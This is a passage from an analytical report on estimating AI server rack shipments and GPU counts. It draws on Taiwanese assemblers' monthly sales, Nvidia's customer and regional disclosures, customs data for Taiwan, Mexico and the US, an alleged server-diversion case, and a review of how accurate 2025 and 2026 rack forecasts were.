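| 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 |

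Rack shipments fall by half although total chip sales stay constant. An analyst who assumes a one-month lag predicts 8,000 racks every month, and by month 6 has counted 16,000 racks, or about 1.15 million GPUs, that don't exist yet. A longer lag doesn't help, because any fixed lag gives the same prediction when total chip sales are constant.

Someone who looks only at rack shipments makes the opposite mistake and concludes that demand has collapsed. The error reverses again when manufacturers get better at building the new product. If its lag shrinks from three months to one, they can build the extra 16,000 racks' worth of waiting chips into finished racks. If they do so over four months, shipments rise to 12,000 racks a month, 50% more than Nvidia is selling chips for.

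Analysts can avoid much of this by using a separate lag for each product and shortening the new product's lag as production improves. They also need to track each product's racks separately, because revenue can hide the dip if the new product has a higher price. If the two products cost as much as the GB300 and the VR200, the ODMs' revenue would be about $32 billion in month 0 and $31 billion in month 5.

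## Who receives the servers and where they go

An ODM's monthly sales figures don't show who bought the servers, so analysts usually start from known pairings of assembler and customer, such as Wiwynn and Amazon. If Wiwynn's sales rise, they infer that Amazon is probably receiving more servers.

### Inferring the buyer from the assembler

Most information about which assembler supplies which customer comes from brokers such as KGI and from news reports, because the companies seldom confirm it. SETN's *Vera Rubin第四季出貨 進補台廠9檔* (2026) reported on 1 September that Foxconn had shipped its first Vera Rubin racks to Microsoft. Newsquawk put the start of Foxconn's shipments in the fourth quarter, so these may have been a few early units. Nvidia later listed Microsoft's Azure among the clouds receiving the racks, which supports the claim that Microsoft received them but not that Foxconn assembled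 them.

| Assembler | Customer and product | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiwynn | Amazon, custom-chip racks | KGI | Fairly firm, though Wiwynn's share of Amazon's orders is unknown |
| Wiwynn | Meta, racks with AMD chips | KGI's forecast, with first shipments in late 2026 | Tentative |
| Foxconn and Quanta | Google, custom-chip racks | KGI | Fairly firm for the two together, but not for how they split the work |
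| Foxconn | Microsoft, Vera Rubin racks | SETN | Some racks delivered, quantity unknown |
| Wistron | Dell, Nvidia trays | Morgan Stanley, for the GB200 | Weaker since Wistron won other customers |

Even a firm pairing isn't enough to calculate a customer's purchases. The analyst needs to know how much of the ODM's output goes to that customer, and also how much of the customer's supply comes from that ODM:

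> customer's purchases = ODM's shipments × share going to the customer ÷ ODM's share of the customer's supply

Suppose an ODM ships 1,000 racks a month and sends 60% of them, or 600, to one cloud company. Those 600 are 75% of the racks the cloud company buys, so it buys 800 a month in total. If it then buys all its racks from this ODM, the ODM's shipments to it rise by a third, from 600 to 800, even though the cloud company is buying no more racks than before.

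Wiwynn's sales may become a less useful indicator of Amazon's purchases for a similar reason. If Wiwynn ships its AMD racks for Meta on schedule, its sales could rise in late 2026 even if Amazon doesn't buy more.

Wistron is a good test of the method because its customers are changing. Its revenue was NT$308.2 billion in July 2026, when Lee reported that new orders from HPE, Lenovo and Oracle would add to its fourth-quarter revenue. By October its revenue was 31% higher. Part or all of the increase could have come from these three new customers or from those of its subsidiary Wiwynn, so an analyst who still treated Wistron mainly as Dell's supplier could have overestimated Dell's sales.

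In a hypothetical example, Wistron ships 1,300 rack equivalents a month, 90% of them to Dell, and then adds 400 a month for the new customers. Dell still receives 1,170 a month, but applying the old 90% share to the new total of 1,700 gives 1,530. That overstates Dell's supply by 31%, or about 26,000 GPUs a month.

HPE and Lenovo are resellers, so the final users of the servers in their new orders are unknown. Oracle will probably operate the servers it ordered. But KGI had already named Oracle in July as a major buyer of Nvidia's racks, so Wistron may have taken over work that another assembler would have done.

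### Nvidia's direct customers

Nvidia knows more about its buyers than outside analysts do, but it publishes little of what it knows. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but don't require it to name that customer.

The companies that buy directly from Nvidia are often not the ones that use the chips. In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) defines direct customers as those that buy from it, including ODMs and server brands, and indirect customers as those that buy its products through direct customers. If Foxconn buys GPUs for a rack that it sells to Microsoft, Foxconn is the direct customer and Microsoft is the indirect one.

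| Period | Nvidia's revenue ($ billion) | Direct customers with at least 10% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to July 2025 | 46.7 | 23% and 16% |
| Half-year to July 2025 | 90.8 | 20% and 15% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 96.2 | 16% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | 177.8 | 16%, 15% and 13% |

The largest direct customer's share of quarterly revenue fell from 23% to 16% in a year, but the dollar amount rose from about $10.8 billion to $15.4 billion. The largest customer may not have been the same company in both years.

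The 2026 figures also imply that purchases by at least two direct customers fell sharply within the half-year. Three direct customers each passed 10% for the half-year, but only one did in the July quarter. At least two of the three must therefore have bought less than about $9.6 billion each in that quarter. Each had bought at least $22 billion over the half-year, so those two must have spent more than $12 billion each in the April quarter.

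These two customers' purchases fell while Nvidia's total revenue rose 18% and its sales to the largest cloud companies rose 13%. Someone who saw only those purchases could have mistaken a change in who was buying the chips, or when, for a fall in demand.

Nvidia's regional figures have the same limitation, because they are based on where the direct customer is headquartered, not where the goods go. Customers based outside the United States accounted for 38% of revenue in the July quarter and 30% over the half-year, which implies about 21% in the April quarter. The location of data centres is unlikely to have shifted that much in three months. Taiwanese ODMs may have bought more of the chips themselves instead of receiving them from American customers. That change would move revenue from the United States to Taiwan in Nvidia's accounts even if every rack still went to the same American data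 centre.

Nvidia's breakdown of its data-centre revenue by customer type is a better guide to the buyers. For the October quarter, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers (the largest cloud companies), up 23% from the July quarter, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, up 18%.

In the July quarter, Nvidia moved one company into the hyperscale category because that company's business model had changed, and adjusted the earlier figures to match. Large cloud companies rent capacity from smaller ones, and Nvidia says this contributed to growth in the second category. Some of the $47.5 billion therefore paid for chips that the largest cloud companies use.

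A server's owner may not be its user. Nvidia estimates that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting computing from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in the same words. Nvidia can also be a user of chips it has sold. It had promised to buy $36 billion of cloud services from some of its AI cloud partners, typically over six years, although that commitment shrinks as other customers take up the capacity.

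### What customs statistics add

Customs data record where servers cross a border, which companies' accounts usually don't. They are also published quickly. Coloma (2026), in *Taiwan Exports Soar to Record High*, reported Taiwan's March exports on 10 April, around when the ODMs publish their monthly sales.

Import values also have an advantage over ODM revenue when customers supply their own chips. Under the World Trade Organization's valuation rules, an importer's declared value must include parts that the buyer gave the manufacturer free of charge. A rack built with customer-supplied chips should therefore enter the import statistics at its full value.

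Customs authorities classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. Heading 8471 covers computers, and complete servers usually fall under subheading 8471.50, for processing units. Subheading 8471.80 covers other computer units, and 8473.30 covers parts, including many circuit boards. None of these codes separates AI servers from ordinary ones, and the same GPUs can enter a country as parts and leave inside a computer.

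The broadest export figures are hardly usable as a measure of AI servers because they cover far more than servers. Taiwan's exports of information, communication and audio-video products rose 134.5% in the year to March 2026, and its exports of all goods to the United States rose 124%.

Banamex, a Mexican bank, has published narrower figures. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (2026) says they cover AI servers but gives no product codes, so they may include ordinary servers.

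| First half of 2026 | Server exports to the United States ($ billion) | Share of US server imports |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 72.2 | 36% |
| Mexico | 60.4 | 34.5% |

The two columns are inconsistent. If Mexico's $60.4 billion was 34.5% of US imports, Taiwan's 36% would be about $63 billion, not $72.2 billion. The bank may have combined Taiwanese export data with American import data, or used a wider set of products for Taiwan. It is reasonable to conclude that the two countries supplied similar amounts, but the exact difference is unreliable.

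US server imports have grown very fast on any definition. DIGITIMES put imports from all countries at $61.76 billion in 2024, about as much as Mexico alone supplied in the first half of 2026. Some of the growth came from higher prices, since a GB300 rack costs many times more than a rack of ordinary servers.

Taiwan and Mexico together supplied 70.5% of US server imports in the first half of 2026, and China supplied 2%. More than a quarter came from other countries, and a count based only on Taiwan and Mexico would miss those imports.

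### Assembly in Mexico, Texas and Malaysia

Mexico overtook Taiwan as a source of US server imports in May and supplied nearly 40% of them in the second quarter. But Banamex describes Mexico as an assembly platform for Taiwanese companies, with design and coordination still concentrated in Asia.

Foxconn has 14 plants in nine Mexican cities and is building a large AI server factory near Guadalajara, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico-Taiwan trade, already growing steadily, has surged this year*. Another Taiwanese manufacturer, Inventec, plans to invest $450 million in Ciudad Juárez. If Foxconn moves the final assembly of a rack from Taiwan to Mexico, its consolidated revenue stays the same, but Taiwan's server exports to the United States fall and Mexico's rise.

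Tariffs are one reason to move server assembly to Mexico. In April 2025 the US government announced a tariff of up to 32% on servers from Taiwan, while Mexican servers could enter duty-free under the North American trade agreement. DIGITIMES expected this to increase Mexico's share, particularly of L10 to L12 assembly. A later agreement cut the US tariff on many Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, and part of the shift could reverse if the rates change again.

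Mexico's imports are consistent with this pattern. S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146.4% in the year to June 2026, reaching 13.4% of its total imports, compared with 2.1% in 2019. These figures cover all goods, so they don't measure how many servers or server parts Taiwan sent to Mexico.

Hardware that passes through Mexico is easy to count twice. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends $3.6 million of compute trays to Mexico, where workers build them into a $4.0 million rack for a customer in Texas. Adding Taiwan's exports to Mexico's gives $7.6 million for one rack. Counting only the goods that enter the United States avoids this. Mexico's server exports alone are also a good measure of deliveries to the United States, because 93.9% of them go there.

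Assembly in Texas has the opposite effect, because no finished server crosses the border if Wistron's Fort Worth boards go into racks at another American factory. Every 10,000 GB300 boards would keep about 278 racks, worth roughly $1.1 billion, out of the server import figures, although the GPUs and other imported parts would still appear under other codes. Server imports could therefore fall while American data centres were receiving more racks.

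Racks that Wiwynn assembles in Johor Bahru appear in trade data as Malaysian exports. In November 2026 Lee reported that Wiwynn was increasing its investment in Malaysia and the United States, so Taiwan's exports will probably include a smaller share of its output.

A server that enters the United States doesn't necessarily stay there. Nvidia's licences to sell H200 GPUs to China, for example, require the chips to be inspected in the United States before delivery. The chips incur a 25% tariff on arrival and then leave again. They count as American imports but never run in an American data centre, though they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the July quarter. American cloud companies also sometimes have servers delivered straight to their data centres abroad, and these don't count as American imports.

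### Servers allegedly diverted to China

Export controls give some buyers a reason to hide where servers are going. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send servers to China illegally. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

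Converge Digest reports that, according to the indictment, the operation involved about $2.5 billion of server purchases in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say about $510 million of servers assembled in the United States went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The servers contained H200 and B200 GPUs, according to Fortune (2026).

The nominal buyer was a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the servers travelled through Taiwan to other countries in the region, where workers put them in unmarked boxes before sending them to China, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters.

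The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff. The Justice Department said surveillance video showed people using hair dryers to move labels from the real servers to the replicas. According to Fortune, prosecutors say the same replicas later deceived auditors from the US Department of Commerce.

These allegations have not been proven in court. Fortune reported in May that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and resigned from his positions at the company. Chang was still a fugitive in March. Prosecutors haven't accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

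If the allegations are true, ordinary sales data would have given the wrong location at every step. Supermicro's records would show a sale to Southeast Asia. If Supermicro bought the GPUs directly, Nvidia's regional figures would count them under the United States, where Supermicro is based. Export records would show the route to Taiwan and Southeast Asia. Even an inspector who checked the serial numbers at the warehouse would have found that they matched the paperwork.

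Converting the indictment's dollar figures into GPU counts requires assumptions about the servers' price and size. At an illustrative price of $400,000 per eight-GPU server, $510 million would buy about 1,300 servers with about 10,000 GPUs, and $2.5 billion would buy about 6,300 servers with about 50,000 GPUs.

Even 50,000 GPUs would make little difference to a worldwide count, since Morgan Stanley estimated that the racks built in April 2026 alone held about 600,000. They matter much more to an estimate for China. Nvidia's licensed H200 shipments there came to less than $0.9 billion in the July 2026 quarter, while the servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 were worth $510 million, including parts other than GPUs.

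## How the indicators compare with Nvidia's sales and with later outcomes

ODMs have built NVL72 racks in volume for only one full calendar year, 2025. Comparing the forecasts for that year with later estimates, and those estimates with Nvidia's revenue, gives some idea of how accurate rack counts are. No company has published the actual total for the year, but Morgan Stanley's latest estimate is about 29,000 racks and KGI's is 25,000.

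### Forecasts for 2025

In 2024 Morgan Stanley reported that Nvidia expected to ship 60,000–70,000 Blackwell racks in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners could charge up to $3 million per Blackwell server*. By early 2025 forecasts were about half as high. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected 25,000–35,000, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tianfeng Securities Guo Mingqi* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025* reports that unnamed analysts cut their forecast from 50,000–80,000 to the same range.

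Morgan Stanley cut its forecast even lower in February, from 30,000–35,000 to 20,000–25,000, according to GuruFocus' *NVIDIA (NVDA) Faces GB200 Shipment Downgrade Amid Cloud Computing Cycle Concerns* (2025). Forecasts then rose again. In August, KGI raised its forecast from 21,000 to 27,000–28,000 in *ODM 財報指引 2H25 GB200/300 需求正向，上修出貨指引* (2025).

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Racks in 2025 | Midpoint compared with 29,000 |
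|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Morgan Stanley | 60,000–70,000 | +124% |
| January 2025 | Ming-Chi Kuo | 25,000–35,000 | +3% |
| February 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 20,000–25,000 | −22% |
| August 2025 | KGI | 27,000–28,000 | −5% |
| Autumn 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 28,000 | −3% |
| December 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 27,300 | −6% |

Much of the error in the 2024 forecast may come from the definition of a rack. Nvidia then planned racks with 36 GPUs as well as racks with 72, and Longport's *Morgan Stanley* reported that the smaller version was becoming more popular. TrendForce's forecast for 2025, published on DRAMeXchange, was for 60,000 of the 36-GPU racks, containing 2.1–2.2 million GPUs. The 29,000 racks in Morgan Stanley's later estimate hold 2.1 million GPUs, so by that estimate TrendForce's GPU forecast was almost exactly right. If its 60,000 racks were mistaken for 72-GPU racks, the forecast would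 look about twice as high as it should have been.

The mix of racks in Morgan Stanley's forecast determines how much of its error was due to definition. The table uses the midpoint of 65,000.

| Share of 36-GPU racks in the forecast | Equivalent in NVL72 racks | Excess over 29,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,000 | 36,000 |
| Half | 48,750 | 19,750 |
| All | 32,500 | 3,500 |

The revenue forecast in the same reports suggests that few of the racks are small. Tom's Hardware put sales at "at least $210 billion", but that figure is a maximum, because it combines the top of the shipment range (70,000 racks) with the top of the price range ($3 million each). It also assumes that every rack is an NVL72.

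Nvidia later dropped the NVL36x2, a system made of two 36-GPU racks, according to a report by Kuo that TechPowerUp relayed. Replacing each pair with one NVL72 halves the number of racks but keeps the same number of GPUs. Some of the cuts in rack numbers in early 2025 may therefore reflect this switch rather than a drop in GPUs.

Production problems also caused errors. SemiAnalysis had warned that Blackwell's technical difficulties would affect volumes more than the date of the first shipments. Even after TrendForce pushed back its schedule on DRAMeXchange, its forecast that rack shipments would peak in the second and third quarters of 2025 was too early. KGI estimated that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron shipped only 5,000–5,500 racks in the first half. ODMs produced about 5,500 in November alone.

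KGI raised its forecast in August because more racks were passing their tests and testing took less time. It also noted that Oracle was still buying the GB200, while Dell and most American cloud companies were moving to the GB300. When a customer waits for the next model, shipments fall for a quarter or two, but the customer may eventually buy just as many racks.

Morgan Stanley's cut in February was mainly a judgement about demand. According to a translated news report on the chip-industry site SemiWiki, the bank cited slower growth in Microsoft's capital spending and comments by Microsoft about more efficient AI models, which the bank considered bad for suppliers. It also thought growth in cloud companies' spending could slow to single digits by the end of the year.

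It was right about Microsoft, at least for a while. On KGI's figures, which exclude finance leases, Microsoft's capital spending in the second quarter of 2025 rose 23% from a year earlier. But the combined spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose 68%, and KGI later put full-year growth for the five largest American cloud companies at 77%.

According to 金融界's *集邦咨询：英伟达(NVDA.US)AI机柜产品世代交替* (2026), TrendForce estimated that the five largest North American cloud companies bought about 70% of Nvidia's racks in 2025. It expected their share to fall to 60% in 2026 as CoreWeave and Elon Musk's companies bought more, so one cloud company's spending plans are weak evidence of total rack demand.

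Morgan Stanley's February cut moved its forecast range closer to the outcome if ODMs shipped 25,000 racks, as KGI estimates, but further from it if they shipped 29,000, as Morgan Stanley counts. Saleem's *Here Is What Wall Street Analysts Are Forecasting About NVIDIA's GB200* reports that HSBC made a smaller cut, from 35,000 to 30,000, amid concern about slow GB200 production. HSBC's new forecast was close to Morgan Stanley's count and 20% above KGI's.

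Morgan Stanley's December forecast, made with three weeks of the year left, was still 6% below the bank's later estimate. KGI's August forecast was about 10% above KGI's later estimate.

### Forecasts for 2026

Early forecasts for 2026 were lower than later ones, the reverse of what happened with 2025.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Racks in 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | KGI | 50,000–60,000 | GB200 and GB300 |
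| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 60,000–70,000 | GB200 and GB300 |
| December 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 70,000–80,000 | GB200 and GB300 |
| July 2026 | KGI | 65,000–70,000 | Also 5,000–10,000 VR200 |
| July 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 70,000–80,000 | GB200 and GB300 |
| Later in 2026 | Nomura | 60,000 | NVL72 racks |

Analysts had underestimated cloud companies' spending. In August 2025, the consensus forecast KGI collected for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was about $426 billion for 2026. By July 2026, the figure for the top five was $753 billion, although leases may be counted differently in the two totals. KGI attributed the latest increase largely to more expensive components, especially memory, which means that much of that increase wasn't for extra racks.

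Growing confidence in suppliers' capacity also led Morgan Stanley to raise its forecast in December 2025. A year later, Lee and Li reported supply constraints on Vera Rubin. These constraints directly affect KGI's total but not Morgan Stanley's, which excludes VR200 racks.

The latest public monthly count is for April, but Kao and colleagues also gave quarterly forecasts and growth rates that cover much of the first half:

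- Foxconn: about 8,500 racks in the first quarter and 10,000 in the second
- Wistron: about 4,000 and 4,200 rack equivalents
- Quanta: at least 7,000 racks in the second quarter

Morgan Stanley's count for the first half comes to 33,700 racks, excluding Quanta's first quarter and all smaller manufacturers. Reaching 70,000–80,000 for the year would require at most 6,100–7,700 a month in the second half, compared with 8,300 in April. Reaching Nomura's full-year figure of 60,000 would require at most 4,400 a month. Either monthly output fell by about half from April's level, Nomura uses a narrower definition, or Morgan Stanley's first-half count is too high.

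TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is another reason to suspect that Morgan Stanley's figures are too high. TrendForce expects NVL72 racks to be worth $710 billion that year, up 214%, which implies about $226 billion in 2026. That would buy only about 57,000 GB300 racks at Morgan Stanley's price of $3.99 million, and fewer if some are VR200s. For the same amount to buy 75,000 racks, the average price would have to be about $3.0 million.

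### The 2025 count and Nvidia's revenue

At $2.52 million of GPUs per GB300 rack, the 2.1 million GPUs in Morgan Stanley's 29,000 racks were worth about $73 billion. But many of the racks were GB200s, and if their GPUs were cheaper in proportion to the rack price, the total could be as low as $61 billion.

Nvidia's quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so its closest match to 2025 is the year from February 2025 to January 2026. Revenue was $147.8 billion in the first nine months. If revenue grew steadily between the quarters before and after, it was about $68 billion in the last three months, for a total of about $216 billion. Data centres brought in about 90% of revenue in the quarter to October 2025. If that share held all year, data-centre revenue was about $194 billion, and the GPUs in racks made up about 38% of that.

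An analyst can account for the rest by starting from KGI's July 2025 forecast that Nvidia would sell 5.19 million GPUs for training AI models that year. Subtracting the 2.1 million in racks leaves about 3.1 million. The table uses an illustrative price of $30,000 for each of these.

| Component | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| GPUs in 29,000 racks | 73 |
| CPUs and networking chips in the same racks | 15 |
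| 3.1 million other GPUs | 93 |
| Remainder | 13 |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 194 |

The "other GPUs" include older Hopper chips, Blackwell chips in eight-GPU servers, and GPUs that Nvidia had sold but ODMs hadn't yet built into racks. If ODMs held enough for one month's output at the March 2026 rate, they had about 620,000 of these GPUs, a fifth of the 3.1 million. The remainder covers networking equipment outside the racks, Nvidia's other data-centre products and any errors in the rows above.

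The figures add up, but this depends on the price assumed for the other GPUs. At $35,000 each, the components would exceed Nvidia's revenue by about $2 billion, and at $25,000 the remainder would be about $29 billion. KGI's count of 25,000 racks also fits Nvidia's revenue, leaving a remainder of about $17 billion at $30,000 per GPU. Nvidia's revenue therefore doesn't show which broker is right about 2025.

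Nvidia's sales do rule out much larger numbers of racks. If ODMs had shipped 65,000 full GB300 racks, Nvidia's parts for them would have cost about $197 billion, more than its data-centre revenue for the year. Even at GB200 prices, the parts would have accounted for about 85% of that revenue, leaving too little for the eight-GPU servers that Nvidia was still selling in large numbers.

If chips took about two months to reach a finished rack, those in the 2025 racks were sold between November 2024 and October 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell revenue in the first quarter of that period was $11.0 billion, and its data-centre revenue in the other three was about $133 billion. The GPUs in racks then account for about half of the $144 billion total, compared with 38% when assembly time is ignored.

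### A conflict in the 2026 figures

The same check gives a stranger result for spring 2026, in which the racks alone seem to account for all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Morgan Stanley's counts for March and April total 16,900 racks. At the GB300 prices in its cost breakdown, Nvidia's GPUs, CPUs and networking chips for those racks would have cost about $51 billion. Nvidia's total revenue from February to April was $81.6 billion. Tom's Hardware puts the data-centre share at 92%, which works out to about $25 billion a month, or $50 billion for two months.

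The racks would thus have accounted for slightly more than all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, leaving nothing for eight-GPU servers. Allowing for a time lag makes the conflict worse, because Nvidia's sales were lower in earlier months. ODMs could have drawn on boards bought long before, but only for a short time at this rate of production. If every rack had been a cheaper GB200, the racks would still have accounted for about 85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

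In the earlier comparisons with Quanta's April revenue and IDC's total for GPU servers, the implied rack revenue also left little room for other products. These checks aren't independent, because they all combine Morgan Stanley's rack counts with its rack prices. They suggest that the implied revenue is too high, but they don't show whether the counts, the prices or both are wrong.

If racks made up 70% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in those two months, the rack count and the price per rack cannot both be correct. Either Nvidia's parts cost about $2.1 million per rack instead of $3.0 million, or ODMs built about 5,800 racks a month instead of 8,450. The two rack counts differ by about 190,000 GPUs a month, so an analyst estimating how many GPUs went into racks needs to know whether the count or the price was correct.

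### Growth in ODM sales and in Nvidia's revenue

Growth rates avoid some of these problems because a constant error in a price or a count cancels out. KGI published quarterly server revenue for Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, excluding Wiwynn. The table compares each quarter's figure with Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter that ended a month later.

| Quarter | ODM server revenue (NT$ billion) | Change | Nvidia revenue ($ billion) | Change |
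|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 824 | | 44.1 | |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1,167 | +42% | 46.7 | +6% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,267 (forecast) | +9% | 57.0 | +22% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,597 (forecast) | +26% | About 68 | +20% |

The two series hardly match without a lag, but they match much better if ODM sales follow Nvidia's by a quarter. Nvidia's growth of 6% and 22% is then paired with ODM growth of 9% and 26%. This is weak evidence, because both ODM figures are forecasts that KGI made in August 2025. The match also disappears for AI server revenue alone, which KGI expected to grow 45% and 34% in those quarters.

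ODM sales should lag Nvidia's, since Nvidia sells its chips first. The ODM figures are therefore early only because they are published sooner. Those for August, September and October 2026 were all due by 10 November, a week before Nvidia reported its results for those three months.

Year-on-year growth allows a comparison up to Nvidia's latest quarter.

| Revenue | Period in 2026 | Change on year |
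|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | January–October | +40% |
| Quanta | January–October | +100% |
| Wistron | January–October | +100% |
| All three ODMs | January–October | About +60% |
| Nvidia, total | February–October | +99% |
| All three ODMs | October | +64% |
| Nvidia, data centres | August–October | +110% |

Combined ODM revenue grew much more slowly than Nvidia's, mainly because so much of Foxconn's revenue comes from phones and other consumer products. Quanta's and Wistron's revenue grew at almost the same rate as Nvidia's. That is partly a coincidence, because both also sell notebooks and servers without Nvidia chips, so their revenue can grow even when their Nvidia business doesn't.

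Adding a one-quarter lag to the year-on-year comparison makes almost no difference. Nvidia's total revenue grew 106% in the quarter ending in July and 103% in the quarter ending in October, so the ODMs' October growth differs from both by about the same amount. An analyst could detect a lag only if Nvidia's growth changed sharply between quarters.

Quanta's revenue growth also differs from Nvidia's over shorter periods. Quanta's revenue from August to October was 4% higher than from May to July, while Nvidia's rose 20%. In September, when Quanta's sales fell 23%, 三立新聞網 reported that the company's third-quarter revenue had missed expectations. Nvidia's data-centre revenue still rose 21% that quarter, so Quanta's shortfall would have been a misleading indicator of Nvidia's sales.

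The next comparison will need to adjust for the length of Nvidia's quarter. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027, which has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer. The forecast implies that quarterly revenue will grow 12%, but average weekly revenue only about 4%. Comparing the 12% with growth in three months of ODM sales would overstate Nvidia's growth relative to the ODMs'.

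### Statistical evidence

ODMs first shipped NVL72 racks in volume in early 2025, so there are only seven calendar quarters of data up to the third quarter of 2026. That gives six pairs of quarterly growth rates to compare, or five if one series is lagged by a quarter. With six pairs, a correlation has to be above 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with five it has to be above 0.88. Trying several lags and choosing the best makes a chance match more likely, so the real threshold is higher.

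Nvidia's revenue also rose in each of these quarters, so always predicting growth would have been right every time without any ODM data. The period therefore can't show whether ODM sales would warn of a fall, which is probably what investors most want to know.

Shen's thesis on monthly sales reports has a far larger sample, but it measures how share prices respond to a company's own figures. It doesn't show that Quanta's sales predict Nvidia's revenue or Microsoft's capital spending, and its data predate AI racks by a decade.

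A direct test would need to show whether ODM sales add to what investors already know, including the forecast Nvidia publishes about three months before each result. For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia forecast sales of $108 billion and reported $115.8 billion, 7% more. The test would check whether Nvidia tends to exceed its forecast by more when ODM sales in August, September and October are unexpectedly high. Quanta's September sales were weak even though Nvidia beat its forecast that quarter, but one quarter is too little to judge the method.
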